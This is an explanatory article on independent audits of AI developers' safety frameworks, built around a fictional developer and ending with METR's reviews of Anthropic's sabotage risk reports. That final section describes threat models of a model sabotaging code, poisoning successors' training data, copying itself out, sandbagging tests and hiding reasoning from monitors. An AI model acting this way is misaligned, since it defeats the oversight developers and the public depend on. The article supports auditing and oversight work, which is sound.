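# Independent auditing of AI systems: how auditors find defects in safety protocols and what makes an audit credible

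## What an independent AI audit is

In an independent AI audit, people from outside an AI company examine whether its systems and safety procedures are what the company says they are. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with stated criteria and delivers a conclusion that others can rely on. Accountants do this with company accounts, and testing laboratories do something similar with batteries and vacuum cleaners. The practice is new for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Its rules are unsettled, and people use "audit" to mean several different activities.

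### The parties and what they examine

The *auditee* is the organization under examination, usually an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The auditor is a *third party* if it is not part of the auditee and is not its customer or supplier in the matter examined. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use a looser definition in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, requiring only that the examiners be outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include a colleague from another department.

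The people who rely on the audit report include customers choosing a model, investors, regulators and insurers. Some insurers now exclude AI-related harm from their policies altogether because they cannot characterize the risk. None of these people will see the underlying evidence, so an auditor has to examine it on their behalf. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more would not solve this, since much of what matters is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret.

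Northmere, an imaginary developer, is about to release a chatbot. An auditor could examine the model alone or the whole product, which includes the filters and monitoring around the model. The auditor could also examine Northmere's *safety framework*, the published document in which it says which risks it tests for and what it will do at each threshold, or its *risk report*, a written argument, with evidence, that the risk from its current models is at a stated level. Another option is to examine the company itself, including who approves a release, who can copy the model's files, and what happens to an employee who objects. Northmere's *safety protocol* consists of the framework and the procedures that carry it out. A *defect* is a flaw in the protocol's design or execution, in the evidence for it, or in how Northmere reports on it.

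Auditors make what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error" when they examine one part and draw a conclusion about the whole. If Northmere uses a more powerful model internally and never sells it, testing the public chatbot will reveal nothing about that model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the system, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They checked this list against 300 recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. It covered all of them except cases that involved no frontier system or did no very significant harm. This gives the list some support, but past incidents cannot show whether it covers harms that have yet to happen.

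### Audits, evaluations, red-teaming and certificates

Suppose Northmere promises in its framework to test, before each release, whether the model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. If the model scores above 40 percent, Northmere promises to add safeguards before releasing it.

A *capability evaluation* measures what the model can do. For example, an evaluator asks it 200 questions and reports that it answered 62 correctly, or 31 percent. The evaluator isn't responsible for judging whether the 40 percent threshold was sensible, or for checking whether the model tested is the one customers will get.

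In *red-teaming*, specialists play the attacker, try to make the safeguards fail, and report which attacks worked. The method resembles penetration testing in computer security, where testers look for unexpected failures and chain small weaknesses together instead of working down a checklist. Researchers often call this auditing as well. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 "auditors" probed generative AI for failures, and the average share of probes that succeeded rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent when they had an AI assistant. This result is useful for understanding how to find failures in a model, but it doesn't show whether a company keeps its promises.

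In *certification*, a body declares that a product or a management system meets a published standard. Underwriters Laboratories does this for consumer goods, and manufacturers pay for it where buyers avoid products without a trusted mark. A certificate reduces the examination to a single pass result, which can become outdated if, for example, Northmere retrains its model the day after earning it.

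*Internal review* is the same sort of checking by Northmere's own staff. They know the systems better than outsiders do and can open every file. But they work for a company that wants to ship, and Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. A company can run a proper internal audit, with criteria and findings, and Kim and colleagues count such work as auditing, but it isn't independent.

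An independent auditor starts with what Northmere promised, then asks for the test logs, the identity of the model version, the score and the sign-off. The auditor may also order a new evaluation or a round of red-teaming to check Northmere's account. Evaluations and red-teaming are tools an auditor can use, but neither is an audit by itself.

Specialists define "audit" differently. Kim and colleagues, borrowing from business accounting, use "audit" only for an after-the-fact check on outcomes, and "assurance" for ongoing work that also examines the processes behind them. Brundage and colleagues call the broader work an audit. A buyer who reads that a model "passed an audit" should find out which kind of work was done.

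### From criterion to conclusion

The *criterion* is the rule, promise or standard that the auditor compares Northmere's actions against, in this case the promise to test before each release. The evidence consists of logs, dated copies of the model, emails and interviews. Suppose the evidence shows that Northmere ran its test on March 3, got 31 percent, trained the model for two more weeks on scientific papers, and released it on March 20 without repeating the test. Northmere did not meet the criterion, and the auditor's documented statement of this is a *finding*.

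A finding is *material* if it could change the decision of someone relying on the report. Two more weeks of scientific papers could well have pushed the score past 40, so a hospital or an insurer would want to know about them. Two more weeks of Norwegian grammar would also breach the promise, but that probably wouldn't change anyone's decision. Materiality is a judgment about other people's decisions, so an auditee has plenty of room to argue that a finding is too small to mention.

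If an audit only checks a company against its own claims, a company that promises little can pass easily. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that claims only "we thought about safety before deploying this system." An auditor could confirm this, but nobody would learn anything from it. They want auditors to use laws and industry best practice as criteria too.

*Assurance* is the confidence that a conclusion deserves. "We found no departure from the framework" deserves much more confidence from an auditor who spent six weeks with the raw logs and reran the test than from one who spent two days with a summary that Northmere had prepared. Financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance for this reason, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four levels for AI. Readers tend to overlook the level of assurance. Accountants use the term "expectations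 gap" for the difference between the public's view of an audit as a guarantee against fraud and auditors' more modest mandate.

### Two views of what outsiders are for

In *frontier AI auditing*, as Brundage and colleagues define it, third parties rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They do both with "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. But they also counted a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels, so what counts as an audit is less clear-cut than the definition suggests.

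The lead author, Miles Brundage, worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024. On January 15, 2026, alongside the paper, he announced a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI promotes policies that would move developers toward external audits and works on standards for those audits, but does not intend to conduct them. By its launch it had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. Its funders include a specialized AI insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, and some of the paper's co-authors work for that insurer or for organizations that assess AI models. The paper's case for a market in audits therefore comes from people with a stake in one, and it deserves the same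 skepticism that they recommend toward developers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, takes a narrower view. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which expressly leaves aside broader AI auditing and regulatory compliance, the Forum writes that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a developer's internal safety processes. It describes three uses for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's own tests by rerunning them or reviewing the method and reasoning, check the developer's conclusions using different methods of their own, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. An outsider in the last role is a supplier rather than a third party, because it does part of the developer's work.

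The Forum and Brundage and colleagues agree that outside auditing complements internal safety work rather than replacing it, but they disagree about who decides what gets examined. In the Forum's account, developers engage assessors at the times and depths that suit the tests. In Brundage and colleagues' account, the auditor can set the measures and widen the scope as problems come up. Under the Forum's approach, Northmere, for example, could invite an outsider to replicate the March 3 test on the model as it stood that day, and the outsider would honestly confirm the 31 percent. The Forum makes fair points about cost, the small number of qualified assessors and how well internal teams know their systems, but these are better reasons to keep internal review than to let developers choose what auditors examine.

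### A short history

Most proposals for AI audits borrow from financial auditing, including lessons from its failures. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), for example, drew on research into financial auditing to propose a system of third-party audits for AI. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In 2002 the US Congress responded to failures such as Enron's with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline audit firms. Audits of algorithms came later and mostly tested for bias. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires a bias audit of software that screens job applicants. Kim and colleagues note that these audits have rarely led to accountability, partly because auditors examined a model's outputs and overlooked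 the organization around it.

Audits of frontier developers grew out of model testing. At the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and those with more worked under confidential contracts. US guidance and the European Union's code of practice both call for independent assessors under certain conditions, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found little consensus on how they should work, what they should cover or what they should disclose. The idea moved quickly into politics during 2026, and Illinois wrote audits into law. On September 12 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with a right to publish their findings after *redaction* (removal) of security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*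 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, also said he would welcome evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). More than 100 experts signed a public letter for stronger independent oversight, as Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*. A month later Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

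### How good is an audit?

That dispute concerns one half of a definition that the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo proposed 45 years ago. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the joint probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, call this one of the two most cited definitions in the field. The other, by DeFond and Zhang, equates quality with "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which describes a good result without locating the point at which an audit fails. DeAngelo's version does locate it:

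quality = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery)

Suppose Northmere's auditor has a 0.6 chance of noticing the skipped retest and, having noticed it, a 0.5 chance of reporting it. The quality of the audit is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Out of ten such breaches, the auditor would on average miss four, notice but not report three, and report three. An outsider couldn't tell the four missed breaches from the three withheld ones. Better detection alone could raise the quality to at most 0.5.

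The auditor's chance of finding and reporting a breach also determines how much a clean report should reassure a reader. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) argues that readers revise their estimate of hidden error according to the auditor's name. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Northmere broke its promise, and the auditor never reports a breach that did not occur. If the auditor has a 0.3 chance of reporting a real breach, a clean report lowers the probability of a breach only to about 41 percent (0.35 ÷ 0.85). If the auditor has a 0.9 chance, a clean report lowers it to about 9 percent.

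DeAngelo expected large audit firms to do better because a firm caught covering for one client could lose the others, and the income from those clients acts as a bond against cheating. The argument assumes that auditors learn about a client over time, which makes later years profitable and worth protecting. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated such a learning curve, and that the link between the bond and the chance of *discovering* a breach was very vague. The second objection seems right, because fear of losing clients gives auditors a reason to report a breach, and perhaps to look harder for one, but doesn't give them the skill to find it.

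Nobody can observe either probability directly, even in a profession as old as accounting. PCAOB inspections recently found a deficiency rate of 46 percent, which the board's chair called "unacceptably high". Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, reply that audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate, and that the market value lost around the disclosure of material restatements comes to about 0.025 percent of the annual average. Both can be true, because inspectors look at how auditors did the work, while accuracy depends on whether the accounts were right, and most accounts may be right regardless of who checks them. Restatements also leave out any misstatements that nobody discovers.

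*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the same multiplication to AI, with an extra term for the evidence. Its model assumes that the chance of reporting a fault is zero when the reviewer and the reviewed are the same, and 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 as the auditor's independence rises. The model counts only faults that the auditee missed, so the chance of catching one depends on whether a second reviewer would miss it too. When an internal audit relies on an AI agent from the same model family as the auditee, the modeled chance of catching and reporting such a fault is at most 5.9 percent for any class of fault.

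DeAngelo's definition covers nothing after the auditor's report. That suits investors, who can sell their shares once they have read the report, but people exposed to an unsafe AI system often cannot avoid the system. For them, the probability that the developer repairs a reported defect also matters. This third factor is an addition made here and is not part of DeAngelo's definition. Repair, or *remediation*, includes checking that the fix works.

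value = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery) × P(repair, given report)

If Northmere repairs half of what its auditor reports, the 0.3 becomes 0.15. The sections below take up discovery first, then reporting, then repair.

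## How an auditor tests a safety protocol

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *compliance review* for an audit that takes its criteria from the company's own safety framework. In an *adequacy review*, the reviewer asks whether following the framework exactly would keep the risk acceptable.

Compliance reviews are still rare. In the July 2026 version of its framework, Anthropic commits to commissioning a review of its main procedural commitments about once a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no standardized external audits of such frameworks exist. However, the proposals and the first outside reviews follow mostly the same steps.

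Northmere's release of its chatbot on March 20 can serve to illustrate them. The company's framework promises a biological-weapons test before each release, with added safeguards if the score exceeds 40 percent. Three other promises also bear on the decision:

- Senior leadership will review significant risks as appropriate.
- A second employee will check every trial conversation that the first grader marked harmless.
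- Northmere will pause development if a model becomes able to hide its abilities from tests.

In its risk report, Northmere concluded that the risk of biological misuse was low.

### Making the promises testable

An auditor can check whether the company kept its promise to test before each release. The promise of leadership review "as appropriate" gives the auditor nothing definite to check, because the company could keep it by holding a two-hour meeting or by deciding that no meeting was appropriate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the frameworks of twelve companies and found that most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development.

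In February 2026, unclear wording led to a public dispute about whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. OpenAI had stated in the system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that this was the first release it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It had no definitive way to measure such independence, so it relied on proxy tests and expert judgment.

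Before that release, an auditor would have needed written answers on whether a High rating was enough to trigger the safeguards, which test would measure long-range autonomy, and what result would count as having it. After a release, the company has an incentive to prefer the interpretation under which it complied.

Redrafting doesn't always solve the problem. Readers of Anthropic's framework pointed out that a threshold about AI doubling the rate of progress could refer to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic explained in its update log, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that it meant capabilities. In July it revised the threshold again, saying it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

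Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess a framework. The reviewer can grade each promise as written, which takes little effort but leaves the grade open to interpretation. Someone can instead translate the promises into *controls*, specific measures that the reviewer can mark as present or absent. Their sample controls for keeping a company's safety argument accurate after release include two designated monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The third way is to grade each process on a five-level scale of maturity, which they think probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs. Controls seem the best choice for most promises. But a company can hold every required meeting and still have an outdated safety argument, so the auditor should also ask what the meetings changed.

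Homewood and colleagues would have the company, or a firm it hires, write the controls before the review, which gives the company a chance to write easy ones. Brundage and colleagues would leave these choices to the auditor. They suggest that auditors register their measures and criteria before seeing any results, as scientists do with trial protocols, which makes it harder to change the pass mark afterwards.

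Northmere's internal release checklist requires the head of safety to sign a dated form naming the model version. The auditor uses this requirement to test whether leadership reviewed the risks. If Northmere had no such document, the auditor might have to report that nobody can determine whether the company kept its promise.

### Finding the claims that carry the conclusion

A risk report can contain dozens of claims, too many for an auditor to check with equal care. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers, each working about one day a week for three months, examined a *safety case* published by Google DeepMind. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one concerned *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not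 intend.

Each reviewer first read the document alone and noted concerns. The team then tried to establish exactly what DeepMind was claiming, including which system, setting, risks and time period the claim covered. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, listed every doubt that could overturn a step, and criticized each other's work. The team also worked out independently how the system could cause severe harm, to see whether DeepMind had overlooked any routes. It checked whether the sources DeepMind cited supported the claims that relied on them. Two reviewers also tried a formal method of weighing evidence, and found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful.

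For Northmere's risk report, the same approach produces a list like this:

| Claim | Evidence Northmere offers | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot guide an untrained person | 62 of 200 questions correct on March 3 | The conclusion fails |
| The 200 questions measure that ability | A memo by a staff biologist | The conclusion fails |
| The tested model is the released model | None | The conclusion fails |
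| Filters stop most dangerous requests | 4,000 trial conversations | The conclusion stands, with less margin |
| Staff know the framework | Attendance list from a training day | The conclusion stands |

The auditor finds the claims that matter most by assuming each one is false in turn and checking whether the conclusion, "the risk is low", still follows. If Northmere's claim about the training day were false, the conclusion would still follow. But the conclusion depends on the tested model being the same as the released model, and Northmere offered no evidence for this because it never stated the claim.

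The Frontier Model Forum advises reviewers to look for flaws such as unstated assumptions and treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Northmere would make the second mistake if it argued that the model must be harmless because nobody had reported any harm. Gaps between claims and evidence are also common in the research literature. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) examined 112 studies and found that many kinds of safety case leave out how recent the evidence is, how much it covers, or whether anyone could reproduce it.

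### Records, interviews and reruns

Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's sources into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organization charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include process documents and approval emails. Operational sources include staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows a task from start to finish. Technical sources include system logs, test results and the auditor's own tests.

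Homewood and colleagues sketch a "minimalist" review that uses only structural sources, for a company that wants to keep costs and security risks low. At Northmere, the reviewer would see a head of safety on the organization chart and a score below 40 percent in a published report, and the company would probably pass. They acknowledge that such a review gives limited assurance, but consider it a reasonable option for a company's first review. It would be reasonable as a practice run, as long as nobody outside the company relied on the result.

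Northmere's auditor also asks for the training log and the release form. The log shows that training continued for two more weeks after the March 3 test. The form has the product director's signature, but the space for the head of safety is blank.

Interviews can show whether this was an accident. Brundage and colleagues recommend asking staff in several departments how they make decisions in practice and comparing their answers with the written policy. Asking what happened at the last release is more useful than asking "Do you follow the checklist?", because staff can simply answer yes to the second question. One Northmere engineer explains that the head of safety was on leave, and that the product director had also signed alone at the two previous releases. The auditor pulls those two forms and finds that both lack the second signature, so Northmere's working practice is to release with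 one signature even though its written policy requires two.

Employees don't always speak so freely. They may fear retaliation or breaching their confidentiality agreements, or believe that speaking up will change nothing. Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which groups behaved dishonestly when they shared a reward. This is a concern at an AI company, where a successful release can raise the value of everyone's shares. Private interviews and anonymous surveys help, as does a clear statement from management of what employees may tell the auditor. Staff may also follow the rules more carefully when they know an auditor is coming, so records from months when nobody expected a visit are a useful check.

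The auditor then reruns some of Northmere's tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Reruns can expose coding errors, biased scoring, or a model whose answers change when a question is reworded slightly. In the auditor's rerun, a stored copy of the March 3 model answers 65 questions correctly, compared with 62 in Northmere's test. Chance easily explains the difference, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The released model answers 88 correctly, or 44 percent. Northmere's promise to add safeguards therefore applied to this release, but Northmere didn't know that.

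A rerun repeats any flaw in the test itself, so the auditor also has to check whether the test measures what it is meant to. The Forum gives the example of questions about pathogens, which might measure the ability to create a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Northmere's 200 questions all have short factual answers. None requires the model to lead a beginner through a series of steps and correct the beginner's mistakes, which is the ability the framework is about. The actual danger could be higher or lower than 44 percent suggests.

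### How many records to read

Now that the score has crossed the threshold, Northmere's filters matter much more. The evidence that they work is 4,000 trial conversations that graders marked harmless, each of which should have had a second check. The auditor cannot examine them all closely, so she has to decide how many to read.

Suppose that a share *p* of the records is defective. A record chosen at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that *n* random records are all sound, and that the auditor misses the problem entirely, is

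(1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5 percent of the records are defective, a sample of 59 misses every defect with probability 0.95^59, or about 0.048, so the auditor has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Rarer defects require larger samples. If 2 percent of the records are defective, a sample of 30 misses them all with probability 0.98^30, or about 0.55. The auditor needs 149 records for a 95 percent chance of finding a defect at that rate, and 299 if the rate is 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance requires about 3 ÷ *p* records, where *p* is the fraction of records that are defective.

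The total number of records makes little difference when it is large. A sample of 59 works about as well for four million conversations as for 4,000. When there are only a few records, the auditor should read them all. If a company made twelve releases in a year and skipped the sign-off for one of them, an auditor who reads only six of the twelve forms has a 50 percent chance of missing it.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognizes every defect in the sample. If the auditor recognizes only 60 percent of the defective records, a 5 percent defect rate is effectively a 3 percent rate, and the chance of finding at least one defect in 59 records falls from 95 to 83 percent. A larger sample can make up for this, but only if the auditor can recognize the defect some of the time.

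Northmere's auditor samples 59 conversations and finds two without a second check. Northmere promised to check every conversation, so even one missed check is enough for a finding. But the sample is too small to show precisely how common the problem is. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 12 percent.

This arithmetic fails if the auditee chooses the sample. Suppose that 200 of the 4,000 conversations, or 5 percent, lack a second check. A random sample of 59 would miss the problem with a probability of 0.048, but Northmere could hand over 59 of the other 3,800, or even 590, and the auditor would find nothing. The selection can be biased without bad faith, because an employee asked for "a few examples" will naturally pick complete, tidy files. The auditor should get the full list, number the records and use a random number generator to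 choose the sample. This works only if the list is complete, so the auditor also has to check where it came from. A random sample also supports conclusions only about the records on the list. If all 4,000 conversations were in English, the auditor could not learn from them how the filters handle Portuguese.

### Four kinds of defect

The auditor has now found several defects at Northmere that need different repairs, so it helps to sort them by where the protocol failed.

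A *design* defect is a flaw in the protocol as written. Northmere promised to pause development if a model became able to hide its abilities from tests, but a model with that ability could score low on the tests meant to reveal it, so Northmere could follow the rule and never pause. In a milder case, Anthropic's framework mentioned a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a danger threshold, but Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

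An *execution* defect occurs when the rule is sound but people don't follow it. The missing signature and the missing retest are both execution defects. In the same 2024 review of its own conduct, Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline.

An *evidence* defect means that the company did the work, but the result doesn't support the claim. Northmere's factual questions, for example, cannot show whether the model could guide a beginner. Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways to get a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. A low score on such a test might mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers didn't bring it out.

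A *reporting* defect is a misleading account of what the company did or found. Northmere announced that "the model scored 31 percent in pre-release testing". The statement was true, but a reader would assume that the figure described the model on sale.

Anthropic judged that all of its shortfalls posed minimal risk. That judgment is easy to accept for a three-day delay. For the incomplete evaluations, an outsider would want to see the results with the missing techniques added, because the company's view that leaving them out made little difference needs evidence.

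One kind of defect can cause another. Northmere skipped the retest, which was an execution defect, and so had no valid evidence about the released model. If the auditor reported only the missing evidence, Northmere could run the retest once, publish the result and skip the retest again at the next release.

### The auditee's reply

Northmere sees a draft of the findings before they become final. Brundage and colleagues want the auditee to have set opportunities to correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed and respond to preliminary conclusions. They also want the auditor to document these responses and include them in the final record where appropriate, so readers can see the objections and how the auditor dealt with them.

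Northmere has three objections. The first is that one of the two conversations listed as unchecked did have a second check, which an employee had logged in a different system. The auditor looks up the entry, confirms that it dates from before the release, and corrects the draft. The other unchecked conversation is still enough to support the finding.

Northmere also says the head of safety approved the release by phone. There is no record of a call, and the head of safety doesn't remember one. The auditor keeps the finding and prints Northmere's explanation beside it.

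Finally, Northmere asks the auditor to replace "did not test the released model" with "tested a closely related version". The auditor should refuse, because the new wording is arguably accurate but corrects no error and hides the 13-point difference between the two scores. Companies often present requests like this as factual corrections, and an auditor who wants to be invited back will be tempted to agree.

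### Right about a part, wrong about the company

Even if every finding about the chatbot is correct, a reader could still draw the wrong conclusion about Northmere. Brundage and colleagues describe four of these abstraction errors.

*Portfolio blindness* means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. Developers usually have many other systems, including unfinished versions, previews for partners, versions customized for a single client, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. The auditor should ask for an inventory of systems before choosing which to examine.

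*Configuration drift* occurs when the product changes after the audit, or already differs from the version the auditor saw. Even if the model stays the same, Northmere may give it a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' questions to a different model. An audit in March of a chatbot that cannot search the web may be of little use in April, when it can. The auditor therefore has to confirm that the audited configuration matches the one customers use, and state which changes would invalidate the conclusion.

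Brundage and colleagues call the third problem *non-compositional safety and security*, meaning that safe components can form an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single conversation may still contribute to harm as part of a larger program that gives it tools and runs it through many steps. Strong controls can also keep the risk from a worrying model low. Testing the parts separately can make the whole look safer or more dangerous than it is.

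The last is *boundary mismatch*, in which a company protects one point of access well and another badly. Northmere might require accounts, limit how fast customers can send requests and watch for abuse, yet store the model's files much less carefully. A thief who copied the files could run the model without any of those protections. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had intellectual property related to AI research stolen.

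Brundage and colleagues propose examining a company's models and systems, computing hardware, and decision-making together. Computing records, for instance, might reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned. They don't yet have a standard method for combining the findings into a judgment about the company, and they call for research to develop one. This is a serious gap because favorable reports on separate components don't establish that the company is safe if safe components can form an unsafe whole. For now, an auditor who has examined only Northmere's chatbot should limit the conclusion to that chatbot, in a stated configuration, on a stated date.

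### What compliance with a weak framework proves

Even if Northmere fixes everything and the next review finds that it kept all its promises, a skeptic could point out that Northmere wrote the promises itself.

Stelling and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. No company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. On this evidence, a company could comply fully with a typical framework and still lack most of what regulators expect in other dangerous industries.

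The scores have limits. The benchmark comes from earlier work by one of the paper's co-authors, and it holds a new industry to the high standards of industries with decades of practice. The scores also measure only what companies have written down, which may be more or less than what they do. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. It's hard to call that standard unrealistic, since at least one developer has already accepted each part of it.

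Compliance reviews could weaken frameworks by encouraging companies to make vaguer promises, since a promise to run tests "regularly" is much harder to break than a promise to run them every three months. After its 2024 self-review, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six and replaced some specific requirements with more general ones. It had sensible reasons, because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing, and nobody could reliably measure the sixfold buffer. But the changes still leave a future auditor with fewer promises to check.

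So a compliance review cannot show that a company is safe, but it is still worth doing because companies don't reliably keep even modest promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. A company that skips retests under a weak framework would probably skip them under a strict one too.

The review still needs to be broad enough, because a purely procedural one would catch Northmere's missing signature but could leave its 200 questions unexamined. Anthropic's framework separately provides for outside reviews of its risk reports. These reviews cover the strength of the reasoning, but they are mandatory only in certain circumstances, such as when a heavily redacted report covers a model above a high capability threshold.

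Auditors can also discourage vague promises. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to identify commitments that are too vague to assess properly. If Northmere's auditor reported that the company had kept all nine of its testable promises and that another fourteen were too vague to test, a hospital choosing a chatbot would learn far more than if the auditor had simply called the company "compliant". The auditor could then compare those fourteen with the strongest equivalent commitments other developers have made.

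## What outside reviewers have found at AI developers

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In each, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low but objected to some part of how Anthropic had reached or presented that conclusion. In May 2026 it went further, writing that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish the conclusion.

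### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic's first report assessed *sabotage risk*, the danger that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties it might later have under its safety framework, and published it with an internal review and one by METR. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low, though not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which customers were already using.

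Anthropic considered nine ways a model could cause a disaster. In some, the model would plant hidden flaws in code or corrupt its successors' training data, and in another it would copy itself out of the company's control. Anthropic gave three general reasons for thinking these unlikely. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks even when a tester told it to, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

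METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared with METR: the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples of test data, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 fell below a capability threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its judgment would depend on and asked the company to confirm them. It followed up in writing and in calls with staff, asking, among other things, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

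METR graded each objection by its effect on the main conclusion. A *minor* issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion, a *significant* issue cast real doubt on a claim without overturning the conclusion, and a *critical* issue would probably overturn it. An earlier version of the review had 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version had 3 significant, 9 minor and no critical issues. Anthropic fixed many of the problems between the two versions, but the drop in the counts doesn't show exactly how many, because METR also raised some new issues.

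Several of the minor issues concerned evidence that was true but irrelevant. Anthropic had cited how easily users could trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that this was barely any evidence about competence. Anthropic had also argued that a misaligned model would gain little from *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on tests, because people give weak models fewer opportunities. METR thought such a model could gain by hiding its abilities until a better opportunity came, or by misleading researchers about the long-term trend.

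The most important disagreement was about the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out while working. Anthropic expected a model with bad intentions to reveal them there during complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but noted that some reasoning is too simple to need writing down. For example, a model might recognize that it is being tested without writing that it has. METR therefore thought Opus 4 could in theory be misaligned in an "instinctual" way that Anthropic's tests would miss. It considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and accepted Anthropic's conclusion.

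METR also got Anthropic to tell the public more about what it had withheld. The final report mentions that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more computing, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4. The estimate stayed confidential, and METR considered this one of the few redactions that mattered to its judgment.

### Opus 4.6 and tests that look like tests

In March 2026 METR reviewed a second sabotage report, about the newer Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* drew on the unredacted text, another draft from the stress-testing team, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

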